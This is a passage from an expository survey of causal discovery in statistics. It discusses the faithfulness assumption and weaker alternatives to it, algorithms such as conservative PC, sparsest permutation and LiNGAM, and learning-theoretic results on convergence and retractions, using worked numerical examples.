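- **Orientation-faithfulness.** Suppose X and Z are each linked to Y but not to each other. If Y is a collider between them, X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y. If it is a non-collider, they are dependent given every set that omits Y.

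Faithfulness also requires more than these two conditions. In a chain X → Y → Z → W, X and W might be independent even though each variable affects the next. This violates faithfulness but neither of the two conditions, and PC still returns the right answer.

If adjacency-faithfulness holds, orientation-faithfulness is testable from the data. The Markov condition guarantees that at least one set separating X and Z omits Y if Y is a collider, and that at least one contains Y if it is not. Orientation-faithfulness therefore fails exactly when some separating sets contain Y and others omit it.

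Conservative PC is a version of PC that checks for this disagreement. It finds the skeleton as PC does. Then, for each X – Y – Z in which X and Z share no edge, it tests whether X and Z are independent given each subset of X's neighbours and each subset of Z's neighbours. If Y is in none of the sets that separate X and Z, the algorithm marks Y as a collider, and if Y is in all of them, as a non-collider. Otherwise it marks the triple as unfaithful and leaves Y unclassified. For the dog bite it would return X – Y – Z marked as unfaithful, which is correct though not very informative. Ramsey and colleagues prove that, given an oracle, the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness, every link and arrowhead it reports is correct.

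They also compared conservative PC with PC on simulated linear Gaussian data, with 5 to 100 variables and 1,000 observations. It was only slightly slower than PC and missed about as many true arrowheads, but it added many fewer false ones. It marked about 30% of triples as unfaithful in sparse graphs and about 40% in denser ones.

These distributions were all faithful, so the extra caution helped even where faithfulness held, probably because some of them came close to violating it. When the test misses a weak dependence between X and Z, PC treats them as independent and may infer a collider. The simulation contained many such weak dependences, since Ramsey and colleagues made one effect in twenty smaller than 0.001 in absolute value. The advantage might be smaller where very weak effects are rarer, and Ramsey and colleagues do not call the evidence conclusive.

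There is also a theoretical reason to expect the improvement. Suppose we know that X – Y – Z is the right skeleton, and Y is a non-collider, so X and Z are independent given Y. PC wrongly calls Y a collider whenever it misses the dependence between X and Z. That dependence can be arbitrarily weak, so we cannot bound the chance of this error at any sample size. Conservative PC makes the same mistake only if it also falsely rejects the independence of X and Z given Y, and we can bound the chance of that in advance. Zhang and Spirtes conclude that, given the correct skeleton, Conservative PC infers directions with uniform consistency. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Robins and colleagues because the skeleton is given and the algorithm can answer "don't know". In practice, weak effects can also cause errors in the skeleton.

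### Triangle-faithfulness

Adjacency-faithfulness can fail too, as it does for the two fair coins and the bell. We can detect this failure, because no graph is faithful to three variables when each pair is independent but becomes dependent given the third. We still can't tell from this which variable is the effect. Marx and colleagues propose a different assumption, 2-adjacency-faithfulness, under which an algorithm can at least find links of this kind and some of the links that cancelling paths would hide.

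Cancellation can also be detectable. Suppose the direct effect of birth control pills on thrombosis exactly cancels their effect through pregnancy. With only these three variables, the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph, pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis, so we can't detect the mistake from the data. Now suppose pregnancy causes thrombosis by slowing the blood, and we also measure blood flow. Pills and thrombosis are still independent, so PC drops the link between them and is left with pills – pregnancy – blood flow – thrombosis. On this path, pregnancy and thrombosis would be independent given blood flow if blood flow were a non-collider, and independent without conditioning on anything if it were a collider. Neither independence holds, so faithfulness must have failed.

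The extra variable helps because it breaks up a triangle, meaning three variables that all have direct links to one another. *Triangle-faithfulness* is the assumption that cancellation never hides a link within a triangle. More exactly, for any X, Y and Z that form a triangle:

- if Z is a non-collider between X and Y, they are dependent given every set that omits Z;
- if Z is a collider between X and Y, they are dependent given every set that contains Z.

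The exam example violates the second condition, because the mark is a collider between studying and confidence, yet conditioning on it makes them independent. Zhang and Spirtes prove that every undetectable failure of faithfulness violates triangle-faithfulness, provided that the Markov condition holds and the graph has no superfluous arrows. (An arrow is superfluous if the Markov condition would still hold without it. The assumption that there are none is called *minimality*.)

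Some critics of faithfulness point out that a thermostat makes tomorrow's temperature independent of whether the furnace is on now, although the furnace affects the temperature in the next few minutes. This failure of faithfulness is detectable, like the dog bite, so the result above means we need not assume that such systems are rare. The standard defences of faithfulness are also limited. The argument that exact cancellation has probability zero doesn't apply to the dog bite, where nothing cancels. An appeal to simplicity may justify preferring a faithful graph when there is one, but it gives no reason to expect one.

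Triangle-faithfulness thus drops the parts of faithfulness that the dog bite and the thermostat count against, and keeps the part that the standard defences support. Zhang and Spirtes think there are good but defeasible reasons to regard exact cancellation as unlikely, and they mention macroeconomic control as an exception. Their result also gives a reason to trust discovery more in sparse graphs, which have fewer triangles. (A stricter version, k-triangle-faithfulness, also limits near-cancellation and belongs with the question of sample size.)

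### Taking the graph with the fewest arrows

*Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) presents the *sparsest permutation* algorithm, which favors simplicity. For each possible order of the variables, the algorithm draws a graph using the same tests as a researcher who knew the time order. It then keeps the graphs with the fewest arrows.

They give an example with the graph X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 and X1 → X4, in which X1 and X2 happen to be independent given X4. With unit Gaussian noise, this happens if X1 affects X2 with strength 0.5 and the other three effects have strength 1. PC then removes the true link between X1 and X2. Sparsest permutation gets four arrows from the true order. The order X1, X4, X2, X3 also leaves out the arrow between X1 and X2, but it requires others that aren't in the true graph, for a total of five. Every order that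 leads to a graph outside the true equivalence class needs more than four arrows, so the algorithm returns the right class.

Raskutti and Uhler prove that the algorithm succeeds, given an oracle, exactly when the true graph has fewer arrows than any graph outside its class that satisfies the Markov condition. They call this the *sparsest Markov representation* assumption. A weaker version, *frugality*, requires only that no graph satisfying the Markov condition has fewer arrows than the true one. Some graph always has the fewest arrows, so no distribution could refute frugality. But several equivalence classes may tie, as in the dog bite example, where the chain and the collider have two arrows each.

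| Assumption | What it requires | What an oracle then lets us find |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the graph entails every independence | the equivalence class |
| Adjacency- and orientation-faithfulness | the two parts that PC uses | the equivalence class |
| Adjacency-faithfulness | linked variables are always dependent | all links, and some directions |
| Sparsest Markov representation | every graph outside the class needs more arrows | the equivalence class |
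| Triangle-faithfulness and minimality | no hidden links in triangles, no superfluous arrows | some links and directions |
| Frugality | no graph needs fewer arrows | one or more classes, including the true one |

The assumptions in the first two rows imply all those below them. Adjacency-faithfulness implies triangle-faithfulness, minimality and frugality, but not the sparsest Markov representation assumption, as the dog-bite example shows. The four-variable example shows that the sparsest Markov representation assumption does not imply adjacency-faithfulness either.

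None of these assumptions gives the right answer in the exam example. The true graph has three arrows and the wrong ones have two, so sparsest permutation makes the same mistake as PC. Zhang and Spirtes (2015), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, explain why this is unavoidable. Suppose the distribution is faithful to some graph H, and let G be any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition. Every independence that G entails holds in the distribution, so H entails it too, and unless the two graphs are equivalent, H entails more. Even a very weak preference for graphs that entail more independences therefore selects H's equivalence class. If H is wrong, the weaker assumptions lead to the same wrong answer as faithfulness.

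Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions*, call such weakenings *conservative* because they lose no inferential power when faithfulness holds. The definitions have to change when there are hidden common causes. If X causes Y and a hidden variable also affects both, a graph that shows each relation separately has two edges between X and Y. One edge would explain the dependence, so this graph doesn't have the fewest edges. Zhalama and colleagues therefore count the pairs of variables that no set of other variables can separate, instead of edges, and prove that the resulting assumption is also a conservative weakening.

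A graph's simplicity can be measured by its number of arrows or its number of parameters. In linear Gaussian models each arrow adds one coefficient, so the graph with the fewest arrows also has the fewest parameters. With discrete variables, a graph with fewer arrows can have more parameters. A graph in which four independent binary variables all cause a fifth has four arrows and 20 parameters, while a chain of five binary variables with an extra arrow from the first to the third has five arrows and only 11 parameters. Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, shows that this can happen even when both graphs satisfy the Markov condition for the same distribution. GES, which usually uses a score that penalises parameters, could then prefer a graph that sparsest permutation rejects, and simplicity alone is not enough to decide between their answers.

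Researchers who search for graphs by continuous optimisation, instead of trying them one at a time, have nevertheless adopted the sparsest Markov representation assumption. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) uses it in its proofs, and *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) adopts it for binary variables.

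### What the extra strength of faithfulness buys

Because these assumptions are logically weaker than faithfulness, they are at least as plausible, and they support the same conclusions when faithfulness holds. *The three faces of faithfulness* explains why people still assume faithfulness by distinguishing its three roles: it narrows down the graphs that fit a distribution, reduces computing time, and reduces the amount of data needed. The weaker assumptions narrow down the graphs at least as well, but they are worse at reducing computing time and the amount of data needed.

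Under adjacency-faithfulness, a single independence still justifies removing an edge permanently, so the first half of PC remains valid. If we assume only triangle-faithfulness and minimality, an independence no longer proves that an edge is missing. Very Conservative SGS, which Zhang and Spirtes designed for this case, tests each pair of variables conditional on every possible set of the others. It then checks whether every graph that fits its provisional answer satisfies the Markov condition. If any does not, it treats the missing edges as uncertain. Sparsest permutation also requires a lot of computation, because it tries every ordering of the variables. Eight variables, the most that Raskutti and Uhler simulated, have 40,320 orderings, and 20 variables have more than 10¹⁸. In those small simulations, it recovered the true skeleton more often than PC or GES did.

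Faster versions of sparsest permutation start from one order and make small changes to it as long as the graph gets sparser. According to Lam, the developers behind one version thought it could be correct without faithfulness, but a later proof showed that the search can get stuck at a graph with too many arrows.

The need for more data may matter more. PC stops as soon as it finds a small separating set, while an algorithm that must try every set also runs tests that condition on large ones. Zhang and Spirtes estimate that for discrete variables and a few thousand observations, tests with more than four or five conditioning variables rarely have reasonable power. In genetics, where a study may have thousands of variables and only dozens of samples, the standard tests cannot condition on all the other variables. A researcher who weakens faithfulness to avoid one source of error may therefore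 add another. These are practical advantages of assuming faithfulness, and Zhang and Spirtes are careful not to present them as evidence that it is true.

### Non-Gaussian noise

We need information beyond independences to get the exam example right. If the relationships are linear, the shape of the noise distribution can provide it. Suppose X causes Y, with Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Subtracting the effect of X from Y leaves N, which is independent of X.

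Now suppose we get the direction wrong and try to explain X by Y. X and Y have covariance 1, and Y has variance 2, so the best linear prediction of X is Y/2. The four equally likely cases are:

| X | N | Y | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The remainder X − Y/2 is uncorrelated with Y, as the remainder of a linear regression always is. But it is not independent of Y, because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. A linear model in which Y causes X requires noise that is independent of Y, so the data rule that direction out.

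The method works because Y and the remainder are both mixtures of X and N. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such mixtures can be independent only if every independent variable that appears in both is Gaussian. If X and N were Gaussian, either direction would fit perfectly. With equal variances, for example, X + N and X − N would be independent.

This is the idea behind LiNGAM (the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. One version, DirectLiNGAM, regresses all the other variables on each variable in turn and looks for one that is independent of all the residuals. That variable comes first in the causal order. The algorithm then removes its influence and repeats the search. With unlimited data it finds the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow in a chain, whereas PC can't determine any of those directions. LiNGAM doesn't need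 faithfulness either. If the noise in the exam example were non-Gaussian, LiNGAM would find all three arrows even though the effects cancel in the correlations.

Non-Gaussian noise is often a plausible assumption, because skewed or heavy-tailed measurements are common. The data can partly test the model. If the residual depends on the predictor whichever variable is regressed on the other, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong. But LiNGAM also assumes linearity and no hidden common causes, and the second assumption is no more plausible for LiNGAM than for PC. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* adds that measurement error can lead to wrong results.

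Nearly Gaussian noise causes the same kind of trouble for LiNGAM as near-cancellation does for PC. In simulations of 50-variable graphs with 1,000 observations, Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM became less accurate as the noise approached a Gaussian shape. They know of no theory for how much data DirectLiNGAM needs for a given departure from Gaussian noise.

Other restrictions can also reveal causal direction. If effects are nonlinear and noise is additive, a model fitted in the reverse direction usually leaves residuals that depend on its input, even when the noise is Gaussian. In a linear model whose noise terms all have the same variance, an effect has a larger variance than a variable without causes, so the variable with the smallest variance can come first in the causal order. In most applications, this equal-variance assumption seems to be merely a convenience, because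 whether it holds depends on the units. Changing one variable from metres to centimetres multiplies its noise variance by 10,000 without changing its causes.

### Correlations in place of independences

Many programs test only whether partial correlations are zero, which is equivalent to testing conditional independence for Gaussian variables but not for others. These programs need to assume that the partial correlation of two variables given a set S is zero exactly when S d-separates them in the causal graph. Kugler and colleagues call this assumption *covariance-faithfulness*. They argue that it deserves the same standing as faithfulness, and they use two examples to show that neither assumption implies the other.

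In one example, faithfulness holds and covariance-faithfulness fails:

X1 = N1

X2 = X1 + N2

X3 = 2 · X1 − X2 + N3

The noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian with variance 1. Substituting gives X2 = N1 + N2 and X3 = N1 − N2 + N3, so the covariance of X2 and X3 is 1 − 1 = 0. They are still dependent by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, and there are no independences among the three variables, so the distribution is faithful to the true graph. A program that relies on correlations would omit the edge between X2 and X3 because they are correlated only given X1. It would return X2 → X1 ← X3, which wrongly shows X1 as an effect of X2 and X3 when it is a cause of both.

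The example for the other direction is odder. X1 is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and N2 and N3 are each 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X2 = −3 + N2, plus 3 if X1 = 2

X3 = −3 + sign(X2) · N3, plus 1 if X1 > 0

X2 affects X3 only by determining whether the sign of N3 is flipped. Since N3 is as likely to be 1 as −1, flipping it changes no probabilities, so X2 and X3 are independent given X1 despite the arrow between them, which violates faithfulness. Covariance-faithfulness still holds because every correlation and partial correlation is non-zero. The partial correlation of X2 and X3 given X1 is about −0.13, since a linear adjustment removes only part of X1's nonlinear influence.

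This second example is less conclusive than it seems, because it depends on the arrow from X2 to X3. No intervention that sets X2 to one of its possible values would change the probabilities of X3, so someone who reads arrows as claims about interventions could deny that X2 causes X3. Kugler and colleagues keep the arrow because they also count differences in individual outcomes: if X2 had had the opposite sign, X3 would have been different. If we delete the arrow, the distribution stays the same, but faithfulness now holds and covariance-faithfulness now fails, because X2 and X3 are d-separated by X1 yet have a non-zero partial correlation.

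That failure required only a common cause with nonlinear effects, without any cancellation. Covariance-faithfulness can therefore fail in ordinary ways outside linear models, and Kugler and colleagues grant that it often does. They correctly note that the usual defence of faithfulness, that violations have probability zero, was first worked out for linear Gaussian models, where faithfulness and covariance-faithfulness coincide. But Boeken, Forré and Mooij have since shown that faithfulness is typical in much broader classes of model.

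Covariance-faithfulness is attractive mainly because it would justify running a fast program designed for linear Gaussian data on some nonlinear data, without first deciding what form the effects take. It does not help with the exam example, which is linear and Gaussian and violates both assumptions.

### Learning from interventions alone

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) go further in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* by not using independences to find links. Researchers often use observational data to find the skeleton and experiments only to settle the remaining directions. If effects cancel, the observational step can miss true links. Mazaheri and colleagues expect such cancellation to be common in biology, where backup pathways keep important quantities stable.

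Suppose gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B, and the two effects cancel. Knocking out A then has no effect on C, but it does affect B, because there is no second path from A to B to cancel the effect. Mazaheri and colleagues call B a *most immediate child* of A because the arrow from A to B is the only directed path between them. Their assumption, *intervention-immediacy faithfulness*, is that intervening on a variable always changes the distribution of its most immediate children, even when other interventions hold some variables fixed and so block other paths.

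The interventions must be *hard*, which means that they cut a variable off from all its usual causes. Given an oracle that reports which distributions change, the algorithm has two stages:

1. Intervene on each variable separately and record which others change. Add every indirect effect that follows. Here A changes B and B changes C, so A must be a direct or indirect cause of C.
2. For each cause and effect found so far, use interventions to fix the effect's other possible direct causes, then intervene on the cause as well. Keep the arrow only if the effect changes.

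With B held fixed, knocking out A does change C, because the path that cancelled the direct effect is now blocked. The algorithm therefore finds all three arrows. It would also get the exam example right, since changing the mark affects neither studying nor confidence.

For 100 variables, this can take 100 interventions in the first stage and up to 4,950 in the second, some of them on as many as 99 variables at once. If the experimenter can intervene on only a few variables at a time, some extra arrows may remain. Single knockouts, for example, cannot distinguish A → B → C from the same chain with an added arrow from A to C.

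In simulations with 10 variables and about 25 arrows, the new method made fewer errors than two other methods that use independence tests, as long as the interventions were strong. The gap was widest when all effects were between −0.1 and 0.1. With interventions that shifted a variable by five standard deviations of the noise, the new method made about 6 errors per graph and the others about 15 to 19. Mazaheri and colleagues attribute the gap to cancellation, but effects this small are hard to detect even without cancellation. With 1,000 observations, a partial correlation of 0.05 gives a test statistic of about 1.6, below the usual cut-off. When the interventions shifted a variable by only one standard deviation, the new method had no clear advantage, even with larger effects.

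Of the alternatives to faithfulness, this one has the strongest case for being more plausible than faithfulness, not just more convenient. In a linear model, it requires only that every arrow has nonzero strength, regardless of how effects along different paths combine. But it is useful only to researchers who can run the experiments. Mazaheri and colleagues recommend independence-based methods for fields such as environmental and social science, where hard interventions are often impossible or unethical. They also assume no hidden common causes.

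Even intervention-immediacy faithfulness can fail without any cancellation between paths. If we force one of the two fair coins to land heads, the bell still rings half the time, so the first stage finds no effect of either coin. To detect an effect, the experimenter would have to fix one coin and then change the other, but the algorithm never does this because the first stage found no effect.

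## Asking for the best convergence that can be had

The alternatives to faithfulness still require assumptions that observational data cannot fully check. Formal learning theory suggests a defence of causal discovery that needs fewer such assumptions. The theory goes back to 1965, when E. M. Gold and Hilary Putnam studied problems that no procedure can solve while also signalling when it has finished. They required only that a procedure eventually settle on the right answer. The principle is to judge a method against the best performance the problem allows.

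### Why every method fails somewhere

Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, gives an example with three variables that each equal 0 or 1. X is 1 half the time. Y is 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 1, and 0.8 when X is 0. The probability that Z is 1 depends on both:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| X = 0 | 7/8 | 0 |

Z is then 1 with probability 0.7 whatever the value of X, so X and Z are independent. The distribution is faithful to the collider X → Y ← Z. But it also fits the triangle with arrows X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z, in which the two effects of X on Z cancel.

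Suppose a government wants Z to be 0 and considers forcing Y to be 0. If the triangle is true, this raises the chance of success from 30% to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1, or 62.5%. If the collider is true, the chance stays at 30%. The government can't determine which is true from any amount of observational data, and a method that converges to the truth in one case must fail to do so in the other.

PC doesn't converge to the triangle when the triangle's effects cancel exactly. Lin points out that the usual defence of PC here, that exact cancellation has probability zero, doesn't single out faithfulness. We could instead assume that every distribution is faithful except the one with this cancellation, where we assume the triangle is true. That odd assumption also excludes only cases of probability zero, and it makes convergence possible.

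### Lin and Zhang's theorem

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, call a graph together with a distribution that satisfies the Markov condition a *causal state*. They assume nothing beyond the Markov condition and independent draws from one distribution. Since no method can converge to the right equivalence class in every state, they ask for three things that are jointly achievable:

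- The method converges almost everywhere. However small a region of states we pick, it contains a smaller region in which the method never fails.
- No other method converges in all the same states and some more.
- Wherever the method converges, it does so uniformly over all sufficiently similar distributions with the same graph.

They prove that, for categorical variables, some method meets all three requirements. Any such method must converge in every faithful state and fail in every unfaithful state whose distribution is faithful to another graph.

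Lin's example shows why. Suppose a method converges to the triangle for the distribution above. It must then also converge to the triangle for every sufficiently similar distribution that the triangle can produce, by the third requirement. The triangle can produce any distribution, so these include all the nearby ones in which X and Z are independent. But those also fit the collider, so the method would fail throughout a region of collider states, which violates the first requirement. The method therefore cannot converge to the triangle here. Converging to the collider instead involves no further loss, so the second requirement makes it necessary.

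This means a researcher no longer has to believe in faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel. She acts as if it held because every method that meets the standard does the same. But the theorem doesn't make cancellation any rarer, and if the triangle is true, the government still misses a policy that would have doubled its chance of success.

The third requirement matters most, since the odd assumption above violates only that one. It is reasonable, because real probabilities drift and a method that is right only for one exact distribution is of little use. But how similar counts as "sufficiently similar" depends on the unknown true state, so we can't use the requirement to work out how much data is enough.

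The theorem also leaves some choices open. A method must fail in a state if some rival graph satisfies the Markov condition and entails all the independences that the true graph entails and at least one more. It must converge if the true graph has no such rival and is equivalent to every other graph that has none. The case of the terrorist and the dog meets neither condition. The chain and the collider each entail one of the two independences, and a method may converge to either. In *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem* (2018), another version of the paper, Lin and Zhang add the testable assumption that the distribution is faithful to some graph, whether or not that graph is the true one. Methods that meet the standard then converge in exactly the faithful states.

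Extending the theorem beyond categorical variables may be difficult. Lin (2025), in *Open Problem*, reports a proof that when the conditioning variable is real-valued, no test of conditional independence is consistent for every distribution. He conjectures that consistency almost everywhere is also impossible, even for smooth densities. Boeken, Forré and Mooij obtain consistent tests only by restricting the distributions.

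### Conclusions that reverse

Lin and Zhang's standard concerns the conclusion a method eventually reaches, while Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, studied the conclusions it gives before then. They proved that for any consistent method there are linear Gaussian and discrete models in which it very probably reports X → Y at one sample size, Y → X at a larger one, X → Y at a larger one still, and so on. The number of reversals is limited only by the number of variables that at first seem unrelated to the rest.

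The following linear Gaussian model, built on their recipe, makes PC reverse itself twice. X is a cause of Y, and raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by about 0.58 standard deviations. A, B and C also affect Y, A affects B, and both A and B affect X. The coefficients are such that the correlations are:

- X and Y, 0.59; A and Y, 0.58
- A and X, 0.02
- B and X, 0.002
- A and B, 0.0002; B and Y, −0.0002
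- C and Y, 0.00002

C is independent of A, B and X. As the sample grows, PC usually detects these correlations in turn:

| Observations | Newly detected | PC's output for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | X with Y, A with Y | X → Y |
| 100,000 | A with X | X – Y |
| 10 million | B with X | X ← Y |
| 1 billion | A with B, B with Y | X – Y |
| 100 billion | C with Y | X → Y |

With 1,000 observations, A and X seem independent, so PC makes Y a collider between them. With 100,000, it finds that A, X and Y are all linked to one another and no longer treats Y as a collider. With 10 million, B turns out to be correlated with X but apparently not with Y, so PC makes X a collider between B and Y. A researcher who trusted this output would believe that changing X does nothing to Y. With a billion, PC links B to everything except C and again leaves the direction between X and Y undetermined. Finally,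 PC uses C to restore the original arrow from X to Y.

Any consistent method, however sophisticated, can be made to reverse its answer as the sample grows. Given enough data from a distribution in which X causes Y, the method must report X → Y with high probability. Some other distribution, in which Y causes X, is so similar that the method also reports X → Y at that sample size and must correct the error later. A third distribution, in which X causes Y again, is so similar to the second that the method reports X → Y, then Y → X, before settling on X → Y. The same argument produces further reversals for as long as there are unused variables.

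This is worse than the usual uncertainty about small effects. A large randomised trial that finds no effect at least shows that any effect is probably too small to matter. In the model above, the undetected correlations are tiny, but they determine the direction of a large effect.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also simulated a model of this kind, with 100 runs at each sample size. PC, conservative PC and FCI all reversed the arrow. GES withdrew the true arrow but did not readily reverse it until Kelly and Mayo-Wilson adjusted the coefficients slightly.

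### Reversing no more than necessary

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that if every consistent method can face reversals, the best methods are those that retract their conclusions no more often than they must. They don't infer from the reversals that causal discovery is unjustified. To measure retractions, they add up the drops in the chance that a method gives a particular answer as the sample grows.

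This leads to a defence of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. Suppose a researcher with 1,000 observations includes a link between A and X that she has not detected. If there is no such link, she will eventually have to remove it. She may still have to make all the unavoidable retractions afterwards, so in the worst case she retracts once more than someone who waited for the evidence. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson report a theorem that the methods that minimise retractions are exactly those that systematically prefer simpler models. Unlike a Bayesian defence of simplicity, this defence does not assume a prior that favours simple worlds.

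The theory also reveals an avoidable fault in PC. In the simulations, at around 10,000 observations, PC's tests missed a dependence about a third of the time. PC then inferred a collider and reported X → Y, although the opposite direction fitted the data equally well and was no more complicated. It later withdrew the arrow. Conservative PC's extra checks prevented this mistake.

That is a good reason to prefer conservative PC to PC, but a much weaker reason to believe conservative PC's output, because the theorem compares worst-case retractions and doesn't show that the simplest model is probably true.

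### Questions that can be decided

For some causal questions a method can do more than converge. Genin, in *Success Concepts for Causal Discovery*, a talk on joint work with Mayo-Wilson, illustrates the possibilities with two coins:

- If exactly one coin is biased, by at least a known amount, we can calculate in advance how many tosses will show which one it is.
- If exactly one is biased but the bias may be arbitrarily small, no number of tosses is sure to be enough. We can still wait until a confidence interval rules out one answer, which keeps the chance of a wrong answer low at every sample size.
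- If at most one is biased, we can no longer do this. To converge to "neither" when both are fair, we must risk a high chance of saying "neither" when one is slightly biased. But if we say "neither" until the data rule it out, our chance of being right never falls by much.
- If either or both may be biased, and we ask whether the number of biased coins is even or odd, then slight biases can make us answer "even", then "odd", then "even" again.

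Genin calls the second kind of question *statistically decidable*. For any α above zero, some consistent method that is allowed to withhold judgement has, at every sample size, a chance below α of giving a wrong answer. The third kind is *progressively solvable*. For any α above zero, some consistent method's chance of giving the right answer never drops by more than α as the sample grows.

Genin and Mayo-Wilson proved that both kinds occur in linear models with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, where the shape of the noise reveals causal direction. If we know that X and Y have a direct link, its direction is decidable. If we don't know whether they have one, the question of whether it exists and which way it runs is progressively solvable but not decidable, because a weak link can look like no link. In both cases we can avoid the repeated reversals that we have to accept in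 the Gaussian case. The drawback, as Kelly and Mayo-Wilson note, is that such methods yield no causal conclusions until the data visibly depart from the Gaussian case.

Genin, in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, showed that hidden common causes take this guarantee away, even if we assume faithfulness. A simple version of his counterexample uses independent noise terms, of which U₁ and U₂ are non-Gaussian, and Z₁ and Z₂ are Gaussian with equal variance. In the first model, X₁ causes X₂:

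X₁ = U₁ + (Z₁ + Z₂)

X₂ = X₁ + U₂ + (Z₁ − Z₂)

The sum and difference of two such Gaussians are independent, so X₁ and X₂ have independent noise and there is no hidden common cause. But the same variables also satisfy

X₂ = U₁ + U₂ + 2Z₁

X₁ = X₂ − U₂ − Z₁ + Z₂

In the causal reading of these equations, X₂ causes X₁, and U₂ and Z₁ are hidden common causes. The assumptions rule out this exact model because two of its noise terms are Gaussian and the two effects of U₂ on X₁ cancel. But if we make the noise slightly non-Gaussian and the cancellation slightly inexact, the assumptions allow the model, and its data are almost indistinguishable from those of the first model. A method that converges to X₁ → X₂ in the first model will therefore, at some sample size, very probably report the wrong direction in a model altered this way. Convergence in the limit is still possible, but it again requires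 the method to reverse its answer in some models as the sample grows.

*Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) endorses letting methods withhold an answer, but cautions that the assumptions behind Genin and Mayo-Wilson's results may often fail in practice. Researchers have long suggested testing both directions and drawing no conclusion if both pass or both fail. But according to the paper, that work left the meaning of each outcome unclear, and the standard software offers little support for formal tests.

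### A guarantee without a deadline

The obvious objection is that eventual convergence gives no reason to believe a method's output on the sample at hand. If we replace any consistent method's answers with random guesses whenever the sample has fewer than a million data points, the new method is still consistent. It also meets all three of Lin and Zhang's requirements if the original did, because those concern only what happens as the sample grows without limit.

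Lin and Zhang reply that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for a good method, and that we should add any others that can be met at the same time. One such requirement is to minimise retractions. This excludes the guesser, which will have to retract wrong guesses that the data never required it to make. But it doesn't exclude a method that returns a graph with no arrows until the sample reaches a million. We also need a standard for how fast a method converges, which none of these theorems provides.

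The other reply is that, in the Gaussian case, no consistent method can guarantee in advance a sample size at which its answer is probably correct, so the lack of this guarantee is no reason to prefer a rival method. This answers someone who proposes a different algorithm, but not Robins and Wasserman, who would rather draw no conclusion without background knowledge. A scientist who draws no conclusion never converges to the truth, but she also never misleads anyone. Whether failing to converge is worse than risking a misleading answer depends on what she needs the answer for, and learning theory cannot settle that.

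On this view, a scientist whose method returns X → Y may assert it as her current hypothesis, adding that her method converges in as wide a range of cases as any method can and that she will give up the arrow if weaker dependences turn up. She cannot attach a 95% confidence level to the hypothesis or say that a reversal is unlikely. If she knows that X and Y are directly linked, the system is linear and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes, she can use a decision method and claim that, whatever her sample size, it had less than a 5% chance of reporting the wrong direction. She still cannot put such a bound on a claim that two variables have no link.

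## Do causes cancel out exactly?

Lin and Zhang's theorem is a reason to act as if causes never cancelled out exactly, but it doesn't establish how often they do. If exact cancellation is common, PC and FCI will often miss real causes, however much data they have. Defenders of the algorithms argue mathematically that exact cancellation is negligible. Critics answer that this argument works only if the strengths of causes are effectively random, and that engineers, governments and natural selection can all make causes cancel out.

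### The argument from zero volume

In a linear model, a direct effect of strength a cancels an indirect effect of strength bc only if a = −bc. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so a point drawn from a smooth distribution has zero probability of lying on it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the equivalent result for all linear Gaussian models.

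Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved it for discrete variables. Take the chain X → Y → Z, where each variable is 0 or 1. Let u₁ and u₀ be the probabilities that Y = 1 when X is 1 and when X is 0, and let v₁ and v₀ be the probabilities that Z = 1 when Y is 1 and when Y is 0. Then

P(Z = 1 | X = 1) − P(Z = 1 | X = 0) = (u₁ − u₀)(v₁ − v₀)

X and Z are independent only if this product is zero, which requires u₁ = u₀ or v₁ = v₀. The general proof has three steps:

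1. An independence that the graph does not entail holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero.
2. That polynomial is not zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters makes the variables dependent. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume.
3. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, and finitely many sets of zero volume still have zero volume when combined.

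Boeken and colleagues point out that the second step originally relied on a property that two-valued variables don't always have, and that Meek's 1998 thesis repaired this gap.

Meek thought the theorem's implications for learning from data were unclear, and suggested that the interesting problems come from near-violations of faithfulness. Unlike exact violations, near-violations have nonzero volume in the parameter space, and they determine how much data the algorithms need.

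### Beyond Gaussian and discrete models

Researchers long believed, without proof, that faithfulness was just as typical in other kinds of model. Boeken and colleagues, in work revised in September 2026, proved a version of this for much broader classes. Unrestricted distributions can't be described by a finite list of parameters, so they have no standard measure of volume, and Boeken and colleagues use distance instead. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

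For any graph, the faithful distributions are provably open and dense among those that satisfy the Markov condition. The points off a surface in space also have both properties. They are open because a point off the surface can move slightly in any direction without touching it, and dense because a point on the surface can leave it by an arbitrarily small move.

| Class of model | What Boeken and colleagues prove |
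|---|---|
| Any distributions | faithful models are open and dense |
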